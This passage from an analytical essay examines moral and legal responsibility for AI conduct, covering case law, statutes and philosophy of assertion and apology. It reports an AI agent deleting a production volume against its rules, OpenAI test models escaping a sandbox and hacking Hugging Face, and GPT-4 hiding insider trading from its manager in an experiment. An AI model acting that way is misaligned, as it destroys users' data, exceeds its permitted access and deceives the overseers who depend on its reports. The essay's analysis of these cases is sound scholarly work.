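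Crane does not identify the user who gave the agent its task. According to the agent's own output, nobody had asked it to delete anything. The user had asked for routine work on a test system and had nine seconds to notice and stop the command. Unless they had ignored some warning, they met neither condition for responsibility for the deletion. In a larger company, though, colleagues would be most likely to blame the user, because they were closest to the incident.

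A discussion limited to the agent's developer, deployer and user would miss Railway, which had the most direct control over whether a mistaken command would be permanent. Its dashboard already delayed deletions, so it knew that customers sometimes delete things by mistake. It also knew that AI agents were using its platform. Abdelwahab writes that they had been for a while, and Crane says that Railway was advertising a new connection for them the day before the deletion. Railway could have added the same delay to its API earlier, and it did add it within days of the deletion. It therefore met both conditions for its part of the failure more clearly than anyone else did for theirs.

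Railway's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. If a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and a nurse then gives the wrong drug, each is responsible for what they did or failed to do, and we don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame between them. The PocketOS deletion supports Kiener's view that there is often plenty of responsibility, because several companies could have prevented the loss by taking ordinary precautions.

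### What changes if the agent acted intentionally

If a human contractor had found the token, guessed that the volume was only a test copy, and deleted it without asking, we would blame the contractor for the guess as well as Railway and PocketOS for making the deletion possible. If the AI agent deleted the volume intentionally but is not a moral agent, nobody is to blame for the guess, which is a responsibility gap by Himmelreich's definition. If the agent did not act at all, the guess was a malfunction, and no gap remains once we have blamed the people who failed to guard against it.

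So if the system has intentional agency, there is a responsibility gap that would not otherwise exist, but this excuses nobody. PocketOS is responsible for its backups and Railway for its API, whether the command came from an agent, a faulty script or an accidental keystroke. Sparrow's claim that an autonomous agent displaces other people's responsibility is doubtful even when the agent is an adult who chooses their own ends. It is less plausible for a system that can pursue a goal but has not been shown to understand why a company's bookings matter.

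Treating the system as an agent may even make people more responsible, because it makes some kinds of harm easier to foresee. Unlike a faulty script, which fails in the same place every time, an agent may look for another way past an obstacle. A company that knows this has less excuse for not limiting what the agent can reach. Matthias treats a machine's independence as a limit on what people can predict, but anyone who gives an agent a goal and access to a live system can predict that it may use that access to pursue the goal, even if they cannot predict which command it will send.

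If the AI agent were also a moral agent, it could be to blame for the guess, and that gap would close. The people involved would still be to blame for their own failures, as they would be if a human contractor had sent the command.

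## What do courts and lawmakers do with the claim that an AI acted on its own?

A company sued over its AI system could try to use the responsibility gap as a defence, arguing that the system acted on its own and that the company therefore owes nothing. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

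After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. This was false, and the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

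Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The quoted words are the tribunal's, and the airline may never have explicitly claimed that its chatbot was an independent actor. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

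Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, and a company is generally liable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. If a person at the check-in desk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Air Canada could not have avoided liability by blaming that person. The argument required the chatbot to have acted only on its own behalf, which is hard to believe of a program that a company puts on its website to answer customers.

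Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms the airline was relying on. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence against a claim of negligence, but that defence would depend on the company's own conduct, not on whether the chatbot had acted on its own.

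### California's ban on one defence

California has since banned the defence that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

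The law defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it does not deny that AI systems act autonomously. In *Request for Signature* (2025), the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, urged the governor to sign it and argued by analogy that a negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame for a bite to the dog. A court can accept that the dog bit someone to protect its food and still order the owner to pay.

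The law still allows every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. Suppose a warehouse robot drops a crate on a visitor. Its manufacturer may still argue that a collapsing shelf knocked the crate loose, that nobody could have foreseen such an accident, or that the warehouse had switched off the robot's sensors. But the manufacturer may not avoid liability by arguing that the robot itself decided to let go.

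Foreseeability is the hardest of these to separate from the banned defence. "Nobody could have predicted what the system would do" sounds much like "the system did it on its own", and the law does not define the boundary between them. A sensible reading is that a defendant may use unpredictability to show that a careful company would not have guarded against this kind of harm. For example, the developer of a coding agent that deleted a customer's files could argue that nobody knew such agents might do this. That argument would probably fail because similar cases have been well publicised. Arguing that the agent decided to delete the files would not help the developer.

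A plaintiff must still prove everything the law ordinarily requires, such as carelessness in a negligence case. The Children's Advocacy Institute says that the makers and users of AI will be "equally responsible or not responsible" as those of any other machine. The AI law is therefore milder than California's dog-bite statute, which makes an owner pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to think it would.

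No court had accepted the excuse, so the ban may seem unnecessary. The letter mentions the Canadian case and a complaint to Glimpse AI, a company whose chatbot had urged a user to commit suicide. The company declined to act and described moderating such conversations as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". These examples show that companies sometimes use an AI system's supposed independence as an excuse, but not that a court would accept it. The letter's more practical argument is that companies could spend years litigating an undecided question while injured people waited for payment. A ban prevents that with little downside, because a defendant that was careful can still argue that it was.

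### Whose words are Google's summaries?

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google tried to share responsibility with the websites its AI had drawn on and with its readers. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held that such summaries are Google's own content and that Google is directly liable for false claims in them (LG München I, 2026).

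German courts had been more lenient with ordinary search engines, which only help people find what others have written. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the Munich court thought the summaries were different because they combine material from several sites into new statements. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made. The owners of those pages had said nothing false about the publishers, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue if Google had not been liable.

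Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a harmful statement readers can understand on its own is still harmful even if further research would disprove it. Checking the links may not help much either. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the summaries' answers were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

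The court also considered whether freedom of speech protected the summaries, but gave this little weight because an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and does not express anyone's conviction. The summary was therefore Google's statement for the purposes of liability, even though nobody at Google believed it. Similarly, if a faulty machine prints "contains no nuts" on a packet of peanut biscuits, the manufacturer has made a false statement to its customers, whatever its staff believe. The court did not have to find that anyone intended to mislead, because German law allows an injunction against a false claim without proof of fault, though a publisher seeking damages would usually have to prove it.

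Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Another German court soon took a different view. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its fragrances (LG Berlin II, 2026). The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that this court saw the summaries as a new way to present content from other websites. The perfume company relied on trademark and competition law, so the two results might be compatible even though the courts described the technology in incompatible ways.

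The Munich court's description is more convincing when a summary makes a claim that none of its sources made, because a court has no other author to attribute the claim to. Google has said that the Munich decision is not yet final. Under either description, the words belong to Google or to the owners of other websites, and the AI system is not a speaker with its own legal responsibilities.

### The FTC and "rogue" AI

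Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objects to describing AI systems as independent actors. He was speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after several companies' AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that summer. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused.

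Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what people told it to do. This is not true of every incident, since nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a storage volume. If a company were liable only when its tool followed instructions, it could escape liability by showing that the tool had disobeyed.

Brinsa gives a better reason for holding companies responsible in such cases. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, but it never exceeded the access people had given it. Those people are responsible for the access whether or not the agent followed its instructions. California's law similarly does not require a court to decide how independent the system was.

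Brinsa points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law. Ferguson's record also suggests that he would not hold developers liable for everything their products do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

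The remarks matter because the FTC can investigate companies under existing law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The FTC can act against a deceptive business practice without proving that anyone meant to deceive, but prosecutors using hacking law have to prove more.

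### Crimes that require intent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and limited the test environment's internet access to one link through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software, got out of the test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the number of actions at roughly 17,000 in under two days.

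*AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from the office of US Congress member Rep. Lieu, says that a human who hacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, agrees that a human who knowingly broke in this way would be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but says that the question is more complex when an AI agent does it. The Act generally punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, and although OpenAI's staff intended the models to hack, they apparently did not intend them to hack Hugging Face.

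No court has decided how to assess intent in such a case. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a part of the Act that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI did this when it reduced the safeguards on a model built to find security flaws and left it a route to the internet.

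A weakness of this suggestion is that the access must still be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. If a zoo carelessly leaves a gate open and a tiger gets into a neighbour's house, the zoo has been reckless about the neighbour's safety, but nobody at the zoo has intentionally entered the house. The law professor Paul Ohm raised a similar problem at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm does not think agents act independently of their creators, but does think hacking laws are badly suited to making anyone liable for what agents do.

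Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases that might help prosecutors. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Both cases show that a person can be liable for what a program does after its release. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update to customers' cars, whereas OpenAI had tried, though badly, to keep its models inside a test environment.

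Whether the models themselves had intentions could matter here. Using Ward and colleagues' test, researchers could ask whether the models would still have broken into Hugging Face if they had already had what they were looking for there. US courts often treat an employee's intention as the company's when the employee was acting for the company. If the test showed that the models entered the systems intentionally, and courts treated AI systems the same way as employees, OpenAI would have had the intention that the Act requires. If the models were only tools, as Ferguson says, only the humans' intentions would count, and the humans seem not to have had the required one. In this case, calling the AI system an agent rather than a tool could make its developer *more* liable.

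Extending the rule about employees to AI systems could make a company guilty of an intentional crime even when everyone who worked there had tried to prevent it. The existing rule can already be harsh on companies that told their employees to obey the law, but the employee could at least have understood why the act was wrong and refused. A conviction for an intentional crime expresses blame, and an AI system that is not a moral agent does nothing blameworthy, so a court has no blame to pass on to the company. Lawmakers could instead create an offence of recklessly allowing an AI system to break into computers, which would punish people for their own conduct.

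In an executive order of June 2026, the US president directed the Attorney General to prioritise action against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order cannot remove the requirement of intent from an act of Congress. Victims who sue under the same Act face the same difficulty, because they have to show that someone violated it.

The requirement of intent is easy to apply when a person deliberately uses an AI system as a tool to break into a computer. It is harder to apply when, for example, a manager tells an AI agent to get a competitor's price list and doesn't ask how. If the manager knew that the agent would almost certainly have to hack the competitor to get the list, a jury could reasonably conclude that the manager intended the hacking. The same instruction would be innocent if the list was available in shops.

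Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce an AI system's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such records can show that a company took a risk seriously, but also that it knew about the risk and went ahead, so they will help only companies whose decisions were reasonable.

### When everyone took reasonable care

People who sue for negligence have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss, but not that anyone intended harm. Proving this should not be difficult in many AI incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion. Negligence law offers less help when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

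A hypothetical pharmacy uses an AI system to read prescriptions. The pharmacy has tested the system thoroughly, staff regularly check samples of its work, and it makes fewer mistakes than human pharmacists do. One day it misreads a legible prescription and a patient gets ten times the right dose. If an employee had carelessly made the same mistake, the patient could have sued the pharmacy under the rule of vicarious liability, however well the pharmacy had trained and supervised that employee. But software cannot be negligent in law, because it has no legal duties, and the pharmacy was not negligent either, so the patient has no such claim.

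Courts could restore the claim by comparing the system's work with that of a competent human in the same job and making the pharmacy pay if the system's work falls short. They would then treat the system like an employee for this purpose only, without assuming that it feels anything or deserves blame. The Civil Resolution Tribunal came close to this when it found Air Canada negligent largely because the chatbot's answer was wrong.

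Requiring a company to compensate injured patients does not punish it for using the safer option. A company might object that it does, since AI systems make some mistakes that no competent human would make, even when they make fewer mistakes overall. But if the system really is safer, the pharmacy will have fewer patients to compensate than before, and an injured patient should not go uncompensated because the system benefits everyone else.

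What counts as reasonable care will also change as people learn how AI agents fail. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced in September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and guidance on securing AI agents. Courts often treat such standards as evidence of what a careful organisation would do. So although the bill's title calls the AI "rogue", the bill could make it easier to show that a person or company was at fault.

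### Liability without fault

Strict liability requires neither intention nor negligence, so it avoids both difficulties. It suits systems that can pursue goals in unexpected ways. A person who keeps a tiger is liable if it injures someone, and a court does not have to ask what the tiger wanted or whether the cage was reasonably strong. The keeper chose to create the risk and can buy insurance against it.

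The European Union has adopted a limited form of this idea. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

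In judging this, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. So Matthias's lift-maker could not avoid liability merely by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. Some technology is so complex that proving a defect or its effects would be excessively difficult. In such cases, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

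The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence resembles the claim that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, but it is much harder to establish because it depends on what could be discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew. A developer could hardly use it for a type of failure that researchers had already described.

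The directive would not have helped most of the victims discussed so far. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, Moffatt lost only money, and the Munich publishers complained about harm to their reputations. The directive would cover someone whose medical device gave a dangerous dose, or whose AI assistant erased family photographs.

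A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the other cases. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. Ordinarily, a victim has to show that a company's carelessness led the AI system to produce a harmful output, which may be impossible for someone who cannot inspect the system. Under the proposal, a victim who proved that the company was careless and that the output caused the harm could have asked the court to presume that the carelessness led to the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend mainly on each country's own law, as the publishers' claim in Munich did.

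### Making the AI system a legal person

Some people have suggested that the AI system itself should pay. It would then have to be a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. Companies are legal persons although they have no experiences, so a lack of consciousness would not prevent an AI system from being one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. The Commission did not propose such a law.

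The attraction is that a victim would have one defendant. After an accident, it may take years to find out whether the developer, the deployer or somebody else was at fault. If the system had its own fund or insurance, the victim could claim from it immediately, and the companies could argue afterwards about who should replace the money.

However, a system would have only as much money as people gave it. A company could assign its riskiest work to an AI system with a small fund and, when the fund ran out, tell the remaining victims that the system was a separate legal person. This would give the company the defence that Air Canada lacked. Lawmakers could require every system to have a large fund, but they could equally require its owner to buy insurance, as many countries do for cars, which are not legal persons.

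Personhood could also weaken laws like California's, which lets defendants argue that any other "person or entity" was at fault. Suppose a jury awards someone $100,000 for pain and suffering and finds the AI system 60% at fault and its developer 40%. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of this kind of damages. If the system were a legal person with no money, the victim might receive only $40,000. Without personhood, the jury has to divide the fault among people and organisations.

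Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in advance. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons in 2024. These laws do not address whether AI systems can act or have intentions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and also declare them "nonsentient", but a legislature can do the first without deciding whether they feel anything.

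## Do language models assert, lie or apologise?

The Munich court held that a false summary was Google's own statement, so it did not have to decide whether the AI system itself could state anything. That question is harder to avoid when a system's output looks like an admission or an apology, because people take such words as a sign that somebody accepts responsibility.

### What the three acts require

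To assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. If a railway guard tells a passenger that the last train has left, the passenger can ask how the guard knows, and the guard ought to take the claim back if it is wrong. A parrot that repeats the same sentence makes no such commitment. Many philosophers add that a sincere speaker must believe the claim and intend to communicate it.

When the guard tells the passenger that the train has left, he is lying if he believes it is still at the platform and intends to deceive, but only mistaken if he has misread the timetable.

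An apology is more like an umpire's call than a report. The philosopher J. L. Austin classed "I apologise" as a performative, meaning that saying it in the right circumstances is doing it. A passer-by, for example, cannot apologise for the guard. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) uses Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology (not the Smith who equates responsibility with answerability). They include acknowledging the facts, being the one responsible, accepting the blame, feeling regret, and undertaking to make amends and not to do it again. Few real apologies have all twelve. A bank's recorded "we apologise for the delay" has two or three, so it means very little.

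### Grok's two notes

On 28 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A few days later, Grok's account posted a note saying that it deeply regretted the incident. The note estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Newsweek's headline said that Grok had apologised. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility for the content".

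Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* pointed out that Grok wrote the apology because a user had asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users told it to rewrite the apology in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

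Some outlets relied on different posts, which also came from the chatbot. According to the newsletter essay *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, Reuters reported that "Grok says" lapses in safeguards had led to the images, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." Reuters later changed its headline.

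### What the companies said

X and xAI did make statements of their own, but the ones described here, as news outlets reported them, did not accept fault. The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users* reports that in early January, X's government affairs account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that it made images only when users asked for them. Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* (2026) quotes him as adding that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X's safety team announced measures the same day to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

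The companies' later conduct is consistent with this. In July, xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By November the company, now called SpaceXSI, had sued users at least three times (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*). That month, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceXSI and other Musk companies over Grok's design. Virginia alleged that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", while the company said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

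Grok's remorseful note therefore matches neither side's position. It contained an admission that safeguards had failed, whereas Virginia alleges a deliberate choice and xAI blames its users. Anyone who took the note for xAI's account of events would have misjudged what xAI was prepared to accept.

A real apology can come through the same account. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI's staff used the account to post that "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced", and blamed outdated code in a recent update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* correctly attributes the statement to the team. The wording closely resembles that of the January note, but in July people responsible for the system had decided to apologise, and they could fix the code.

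### Playing a part

One explanation of the two notes is that Grok was playing two characters. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of chatbots this way in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model has learned from an enormous amount of text to imitate the way many kinds of people talk, and the prompt and the conversation so far narrow down which kind it imitates. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may then name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

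On this view, asking which note showed Grok's real attitude is like asking an actor who plays both Hamlet and Claudius whether he is sorry about the old king's death. The comparison is imperfect because the actor has opinions of his own, and Shanahan and colleagues doubt that there is any such voice behind a model's characters. They also stress that playing a part can do real damage. A person whom a chatbot tricks into sending money loses that money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

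Describing a system as playing a role explains less when the character stays the same. If a system behaved like a cautious accountant with every user and under every prompt, we could predict its behaviour from that character alone, and it would hardly matter whether we said it was playing a cautious accountant or was itself cautious. Grok was not this consistent, since it stopped expressing remorse at the next request.

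Magnus and colleagues discuss another proposal, Fintan Mallory's view that chatbot users are playing a useful game of make-believe. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt, the fiction of a hunter in the sky helps you find the stars, even if neither of you believes it. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's sentence as a claim and check whether it is true, without supposing that anyone is making that claim.

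Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertions but argue that it fails for apologies, because we learn nothing about the world by pretending that a chatbot is sorry. In their example, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that its earlier advice had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, without being told what the advice was about. An apology would be informative if a chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none. Grok's apology was uninformative because Grok would express either remorse or defiance about the same image on request.

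### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They call text "soft" bullshit if it is produced without concern for the truth, and "hard" bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program's purpose is to produce text that reads like human writing. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions.

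We can test whether a system is indifferent to the truth, if that means that the truth makes no difference to what it writes. The Othello-playing model would not count as indifferent, because its moves depended on how it represented the board. Developers also reward models for correct answers. Hicks and colleagues could reply that responding to rewards is not the same as caring about the truth. But a student who works only for marks may not care about the truth either, and we don't call her correct proofs bullshit. The word fits better when a model answers confidently without any basis for its answer.

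Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth doesn't quite fit apologies, which are neither true nor false. Magnus and colleagues suggest that one could extend it to cover indifference to the moral record, meaning who did what to whom and why it was wrong. Grok's notes are a good example of this indifference.

### Taking the verbs literally

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what chatbots appear to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that these abilities imply others. For example, something that answers a question must understand it, have a belief about the answer and intend to give it. They do not accept that a model "just" predicts the next word, any more than we accept that a person is just a collection of firing neurons.

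However, journalists found it as natural to write "Grok apologised" as "Grok answered". Cappelen and Dever can reply that a natural description is only a starting point that later evidence can overturn, as the defiant note did here. But then "answered" and "believes" have to pass similar tests.

On most of the theories of belief that Semler discusses, a language model's behaviour can be good evidence that it believes something. For example, a model might say that Canberra is the capital of Australia however the question is phrased, keep to this when a user insists on Sydney, and send a traveller who needs a government office to Canberra. The model would also write a speech in favour of Sydney if asked, but this need not count against its believing that Canberra is the capital, because school debaters also argue for positions they don't hold.

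Magnus and colleagues argue that even a chatbot with beliefs about the world might have none about itself, however often it writes "I". An apology has to include the thought that *I* did it. Marta lacked this kind of knowledge about herself when her neighbour shouted about her test result.

### Being held to one's word

A system might have beliefs and still be unable to commit itself to anything. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers track what each of them has claimed and whether they are entitled to claim it. Someone who makes a claim invites others to challenge it, and loses standing if they cannot back it up. On Fenoglio's account, a chatbot has no such standing, and its output counts for something only when a person takes it up. That person or their institution then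 answers for it. Making the model more capable does not change this, because it lacks a position in a social practice, not an ability. Keshet also concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

Fenoglio's view explains why it would be pointless to hold Grok to its statement that xAI was reviewing the matter. But it may be too demanding as an account of assertion. A dying man who tells a nurse where he buried some money has asserted something, although nobody will be able to hold him to it. Fenoglio could answer that the man belongs to a community whose members hold one another to their word, and that his death doesn't change the kind of act he performed.

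However, people can admit new members to that community. Companies got their standing from law and custom, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a similar position. Accountability cannot pass to today's chatbots, because no existing arrangement lets them honour a commitment or face consequences for breaking one.

### "Hallucination"

Each of these accounts has its own word for the false things chatbots write. The usual word is "hallucination", which in people means perceiving something that isn't there. A language model that invents a court case has not misperceived anything, so Fenoglio calls the term a misnomer. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with false ones. It doesn't suggest faulty perception, but it implies that the model believes what it has made up. "Bullshit" implies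 that the model is indifferent to the truth, and "lie" implies that it had the right answer and hid it. "Error" implies the least about the model, but it doesn't distinguish an invented court case from a real one with the wrong date.

Fenoglio would describe the invented case as fluent text without entitlement, and thinks a hallucination arises only when readers expect more of the text than the system can offer. But one model may invent answers far more often than another when the same people ask both the same questions, and readers' expectations cannot explain that difference.

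AI companies also benefit from the view that the problem lies with the reader. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) put "hallucinations" in quotation marks, attribute them to AI's "probabilistic" nature, and make the user responsible for checking the output. But developers still choose how much to train a model to output "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

### Who stands behind the words

If a chatbot cannot commit itself to a claim, the person who uses its output may still do so. Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT for a letter telling her landlord that the boiler has been broken for three weeks, then reads, signs and sends it. She has asserted that the boiler is broken, just as a minister asserts what is in a speech that an aide wrote. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) fit this case well, since they make the user the owner of the output and responsible for it. They also forbid users to claim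 that a human wrote the output, but by signing the letter the tenant vouches only for what it says about the boiler.

A customer who consults a company's chatbot is in the landlord's position rather than the tenant's. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own policy on bereavement fares; he wasn't commissioning a paragraph to put his name to. So it makes sense that the tribunal treated the answer as the airline's.

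SpaceXSI's terms put every user in the tenant's position. They make users responsible for the output and state that it may not represent the company's views. This is reasonable for someone who asks for a limerick and posts it, but not for someone who asks how to cancel a subscription. A contract between a company and its users also can't determine what either owes to other people, such as a girl shown in an image. The same is true of the separate terms for Grok on X.

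Grok's remorseful note is harder to attribute to anyone. The user who requested it asked for a note in Grok's name, so the user was not apologising. Nothing suggests that anyone at xAI approved it. But xAI had given Grok a public account on Musk's own network, and the note included the factual claim that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Readers had some reason to expect a company's chatbot to be accurate about the company's actions, so it seems fair to hold xAI to the claim unless it issued a correction.

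The apology cannot become xAI's in the same way. A court can hold a company to a statement it never meant to make, as the Munich court did with Google, but nobody can accept fault without meaning to. If xAI did not intend to apologise, then nobody apologised for the image, although several newspapers reported an apology.

### Lying without standing

Small children and anonymous callers can lie, so lying does not require any particular standing. Whether a statement is a lie depends on how it relates to what the speaker takes to be true and to the effect the speaker wants, and we can look for both in a system that pursues goals.

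In an experiment published in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. The model was under pressure to make money and had been told that management did not approve of insider trading. When it received a tip about a coming merger, it often bought the shares anyway. In notes that its manager could not see, it wrote that it should keep the tip secret, and it then wrote to the manager that it had acted on market trends.

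"Lied" seems to describe this correctly. The model had the relevant fact, its report contradicted its notes, and the false report would have kept the manager from finding out. The notes are not conclusive, because a model can write down reasoning that did not produce its answer. To check, researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test of intention by telling the model that the manager already knew about the tip. If it then gave the real reason for the purchase, this would be evidence that it had given the false one to deceive. If it still cited market trends, it might just have been writing what traders' reports usually contain.

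Someone who accepts Fenoglio's account can object that a system which cannot commit itself to a claim cannot assert one, and so cannot lie, because lying is a kind of asserting. They could call the behaviour deception instead, since people can deceive without asserting anything, for instance by planting a false footprint. The manager can learn from either word that the system's reports may be false when the truth would hinder its goal. Neither word implies that the model is to blame, any more than "lied" does when we say it of a three-year-old.

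Grok's January notes were not lies in this sense, because nothing suggests that Grok tracked whether it was sorry and then hid the answer.

### Why "apologise" fails

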